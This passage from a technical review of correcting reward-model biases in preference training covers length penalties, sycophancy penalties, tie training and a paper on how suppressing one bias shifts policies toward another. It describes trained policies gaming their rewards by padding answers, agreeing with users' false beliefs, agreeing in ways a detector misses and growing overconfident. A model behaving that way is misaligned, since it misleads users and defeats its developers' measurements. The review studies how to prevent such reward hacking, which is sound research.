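They also used MultiPref, a dataset with 227 real annotators. DPO lengthened the small model's answers from 289 tokens to 384, while BA-DPO lengthened them to between 335 and 341. To judge whether BA-DPO had corrected length by the right amount, they compared how well each policy predicted labels on pairs with a large difference in length and on other pairs. The DPO policy did 13 percentage points better on the pairs with a large difference, and the BA-DPO policies did 0 to 2 points better. With Park and colleagues' length penalty, answers averaged 311 tokens, but the policy did 4 points worse on those pairs, which suggests overcorrection.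 Even a gap of zero doesn't prove that a method removed only the bias, because annotators with good reasons to choose longer answers would also make those pairs easier to predict.

For agreement with a false belief, Shapira and colleagues calculate how large a penalty should be. Among all policies that agree no more often than the starting model, they look for the one closest to the ordinary trained policy. Their Theorem 6 proves that training finds this policy if the developer subtracts

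$$\lambda(x) = \max\left\{0,\ \frac{1}{t}\log\frac{m_1(x)}{m_0(x)}\right\}$$

from the reward of every agreeing response. Here $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the averages of $e^{t\,r}$ over the starting model's agreeing and correcting responses. In the earlier example where agreeing responses score 0.3 points above corrections, the penalty is 0.3. Agreement then stays at 20% instead of rising to 53% at $t = 5$.

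The right penalty can change with the optimization pressure. In the example where a few corrections score very highly, it is 0.53 at $t = 0.75$ but zero at $t = 3$, where training reduces agreement without a penalty. Calculating a penalty for every prompt would take too much computation, so Shapira and colleagues also derive a single penalty that keeps agreement from rising on average.

The correction, a penalty on agreement, was not tested. It requires knowledge of which users are wrong and a detector that recognizes agreement. A policy could learn to agree in ways the detector misses, for example by framing the facts selectively. The penalty also does not remove sycophancy already present in the starting model.

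### Deciding what counts as an error

Deciding that a feature shouldn't count is a value judgement that can't be derived from the labels. In the earlier case, readers value length at 0.1 points per unit and annotators mistakenly add another 0.2. Subtracting the full 0.3 would teach the policy to leave out detail that readers want.

A correction based on length treats a worked example and a repeated conclusion alike if they add the same number of words. At any strength, it either removes some of the reward for the example or leaves some of the reward for the repetition. *Reward Bias Substitution* distinguishes this problem from subtracting too much, which a developer can fix by subtracting less.

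*BA-DPO* recommends involving the people the choice affects. Different groups of users could reasonably want different corrections. Someone learning to program may want a worked example that an experienced programmer would call padding.

### Comparisons with a known answer

A developer can also create comparisons, called counterfactual pairs, by editing responses, for example by padding an answer without adding information and labeling the original as better. Bharadwaj and colleagues used counterfactual pairs to reduce reward models' preference for jargon and vague answers. But because the padded answer always loses, padding pairs keep lowering the weight on length even after it reaches zero, so too many of them would make the model penalize length.

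Ties avoid this. A tie is a pair of equally good responses that differ only in surface features, and a coin toss decides which one to label as better. Moya and colleagues prove that adding ties makes a simplified policy rely less on those features.

The derivation is short. Let a reward model have weights $w_q$ on quality and $w_\ell$ on length, and let the two responses differ by $d$ units of length. One then leads the other by $m = w_\ell\,d$. The average loss over the two possible labels is

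$$-\tfrac12\big[\log\sigma(m) + \log\sigma(-m)\big],$$

and its derivative with respect to $m$ is $\tfrac12\tanh(m/2)$. To get the gradient for each weight, multiply this by the difference between the responses in that feature:

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial w_q} = \tfrac12\tanh\!\left(\frac m2\right)\times 0 = 0, \qquad \frac{\partial}{\partial w_\ell} = \tfrac12\tanh\!\left(\frac m2\right)\times d.$$

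A tie has no direct effect on the quality weight because the responses don't differ in quality. It pushes the length weight towards zero and has no effect once that weight is zero.

In an earlier example, winners were 0.15 units longer than losers on average, and the fitted length weight was 0.3. If the developer adds one tie with a length difference of 2 units for every ordinary comparison, the average squared difference rises from 1 to 2.5. The average difference between winners and losers falls to 0.075, so the weight becomes $2 \times 0.075/2.5 = 0.06$.

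The developer has to toss the coin rather than ask the annotators, whose labels would teach the bias again.

Ties also remove useful reliance on length. In the earlier example, where the model could measure quality only roughly, the best weights were 0.5 on its estimate of quality and 0.4 on length. With the same number of ties, the best weights become 0.71 and 0.05, if the model's estimate of quality is the same for both versions. The score then accounts for 75% of the variation in true quality differences on ordinary pairs, down from 82%. In exchange, a policy would raise its score less by padding its answers.

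In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya and colleagues look for the most useful ties. They train a model on ordinary comparisons, create ties by changing the surface features of winning responses, and keep the ties whose two versions differ most in reward. If the two versions receive equal rewards, the gradient is zero and training on the tie doesn't change the model. They tested this method on the earlier hotel task with the correlation between irrelevant features and quality reversed. Accuracy was 92.1% with 500 selected ties and 74.6% with 500 random ones. In a second task, where the number of emojis misleadingly predicted which response was safe, the corresponding accuracies were 68.4% and 59.3%.

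These methods all assume that the edit leaves quality unchanged. That is true by construction when a hotel's building age doesn't affect its value, but cutting 500 words from an answer about databases might remove a necessary warning. The two responses would then differ in quality, and the coin toss would also weaken the weight on quality. Selecting ties by their difference in reward could make this worse, because a good reward model will give the two versions very different scores if the edit damaged one of them. Moya and colleagues leave open how to construct reliable ties.

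Careful judges could check the edits. A reply in the discussion of *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better* acknowledges that such ties can't take a model beyond the judges' understanding. The ties would still reduce the model's reliance on what looks good at a glance.

Some datasets already contain ties, here pairs in which both answers are factually correct. *Style-Debiased DPO* (Yamamoto and Kawahara, 2026) teaches a model new facts using pairs of a reference answer and the model's own answer, with the reference always labeled as better. But about two-thirds of the model's answers are factually correct and differ from the reference mainly in style. A judge model identifies these style pairs, and the method reverses their labels and weights them to cancel the preference for the reference style. With three style pairs and two pairs in which the model's answer is factually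 wrong, each reversed pair gets a weight of two-thirds, because $2 - 3 \times \tfrac23 = 0$. The resulting model answered 98.2% of questions correctly on a test of facts that change over time. The cancellation is exact only at the start of training, and only if style differs in the same way in every pair. It also depends on the judge recognizing factual errors.

### Changing the labelling task

Better labelling could prevent the errors that come from any feature annotators use as a substitute for quality. A developer might give annotators more time, provide a machine to run code on, or hire people who know the subject. Access to a tool is not enough, because Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers could look facts up but still missed most errors in authoritative-sounding answers. Asking annotators to check for specific errors before they rate an answer seems more promising.

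To tell whether such a change reduces directional error, a developer has to measure accuracy separately for pairs where the longer response is better and pairs where the shorter one is. None of the studies discussed here does this while varying annotators' time or tools. The earlier formula for close comparisons shows why average accuracy isn't enough. The table covers pairs in which 90% of careful readers prefer the same response. It starts with an annotator who sees a fifth of the difference in quality and gives the longer response a bonus of 0.5.

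| Labelling condition | Correct when the shorter response is better | Correct when the longer response is better | Average accuracy | Quality lead that cancels the length bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting condition | 48% | 72% | 60% | 2.5 points |
| Sees three-fifths of the difference | 69% | 86% | 78% | 0.8 points |
| Sees the whole difference | 85% | 94% | 89% | 0.5 points |
| Sees a fifth, but halves the length bonus | 55% | 67% | 61% | 1.25 points |

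A warning about length might produce the last row. The warning would look useless because average accuracy would hardly change, but it would halve the quality a policy could give up for more length. Tools that make quality easier to see would improve both measures.

Developers could also let annotators abstain when they can't tell which response is better. In *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) adapted DPO to two statistical models that give ties their own probability. In translation and summarization, labelled ties reduced performance with ordinary DPO but not with the adapted versions. This shows that developers can use abstentions in training, but not that abstaining makes annotators less biased.

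An annotator who doesn't notice the influence of length won't abstain because of it. For example, two responses might be equally good, but length gives the longer one a perceived lead of 1.2 points. In one of the two models, a response wins with probability $\sigma(\text{lead} - c)$, and the remaining cases are ties. With $c = 1$, annotators choose the longer response 55% of the time, choose the shorter one 10% of the time and otherwise abstain. Discarding the abstentions would strengthen the learned bias, because the longer response would win 85% of the remaining labels, compared with 77% if annotators had to choose. Fitting the abstentions as ties would avoid this increase but still recover the erroneous lead of 1.2 points.

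### When a correction moves the bias

*Reward Bias Substitution* presents the main criticism of methods that target one feature, which is that the policy may exploit another feature when a developer suppresses the first. This can happen because responses have many correlated features that a reward model may wrongly favour.

The paper shows this with the small language model Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and a Skywork reward model. The researchers subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward for every 100 tokens and trained four policies with each penalty.

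| | No length penalty | Strongest length penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average response length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Chance that a correct answer has higher stated confidence than a wrong one | 72% | 65% |
| Correct answers to open-ended factual questions | 56% | 41% |

The penalty shortened responses as intended. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change, so a developer who tested only that would have missed the harm. Without the penalty, stated confidence and accuracy stayed at the starting model's level, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the decline.

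The paper's explanation is that hedging takes extra words, so a length penalty discourages it. The reweighting formula from the previous section shows how this works. Let length and confidence both have a standard deviation of 1, with a correlation of −0.4, and let the reward for length be 0.3 points per unit. Removing that reward at $t = 5$ makes the trained policy more confident by

$$5 \times 0.3 \times 0.4 = 0.6$$

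standard deviations, even though the reward for confidence hasn't changed. If better responses also tend to be longer, with a correlation of 0.3 and the same standard deviation, quality falls by $5 \times 0.3 \times 0.3 = 0.45$.

The experiment doesn't show how much of the lost accuracy came from overconfidence. Stated confidence rose by only 0.04, while accuracy fell by 15 percentage points. Some of that fall may have happened because shorter responses left out useful reasoning. The length penalty would still have failed there, but through overcorrection rather than a shift to another feature.

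A length penalty might also encourage sycophancy. The paper analyses 14,375 responses from eight models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. After accounting for the model and prompt, responses that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others. But in the training experiment, the penalty did not clearly change sycophancy.

### Testing corrections on trained policies

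*Reward Bias Substitution* proves that testing a corrected reward on a fixed set of responses can't rule out these failures. The proof uses four starting models with different correlations between features. The reward, its correction and the test responses are the same in all four cases, so the test scores are identical. After training, however, the four policies show every combination of two outcomes: the policy improves or gets worse, and another surface feature shifts or doesn't. Even knowing the true quality of every test response wouldn't reveal which combination will occur.

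The result depends on the test responses coming from a different distribution than the starting model's. If they come from the starting model, a developer can reweight them to predict the trained policy's behaviour. The prediction becomes unreliable when training moves the policy far from the starting model, because few of the sampled responses then resemble those the trained policy produces.

The paper therefore advises developers to test the corrected reward in best-of-N or a short training run, preferably with at least two unrelated starting models. Developers should report changes in length, confidence and sycophancy as well as correctness, and check whether the correction changed the scale of the reward, since doubling every score has the same effect as doubling the optimization pressure. These tests can only rule out shifts in the features the developer measures.

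Few published corrections have been tested this way. Of the 30 works the paper surveys, none reports all the evidence the paper requires. Five show true reward falling in at least one setting, including two where the fall appeared in the paper's own re-tests. Another twelve report that trained policies improved but don't track enough other features to rule out a shift.

*BA-DPO* measured length and formatting in trained policies and found that Park and colleagues' length penalty, at its published strength, cut answers to 138 tokens and raised the share with Markdown formatting from 58% to 70%. The BA-DPO method can correct several features at once, but when the researchers named only one of two planted biases, the other stayed in the policy. Their main tests didn't measure confidence or sycophancy.

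Trusted labels can correct errors that nobody has identified. *ABC-Align* also tested a policy on school mathematics problems, using correct answers as the trusted signal for 5% of the prompts and a noisy reward model for the rest. The policy solved 72.1% of new problems, about two percentage points more than with the next-best method. This result directly measures correctness after optimization, but the paper doesn't report whether the policy became wordier or more confident.

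Tied pairs can differ in many surface features at once, which leaves fewer for a policy to exploit. In the hotel task, each edit changed seven irrelevant fields. But the model in that task chose between two given hotels, so the results don't show what a policy would do if it could write its own descriptions.
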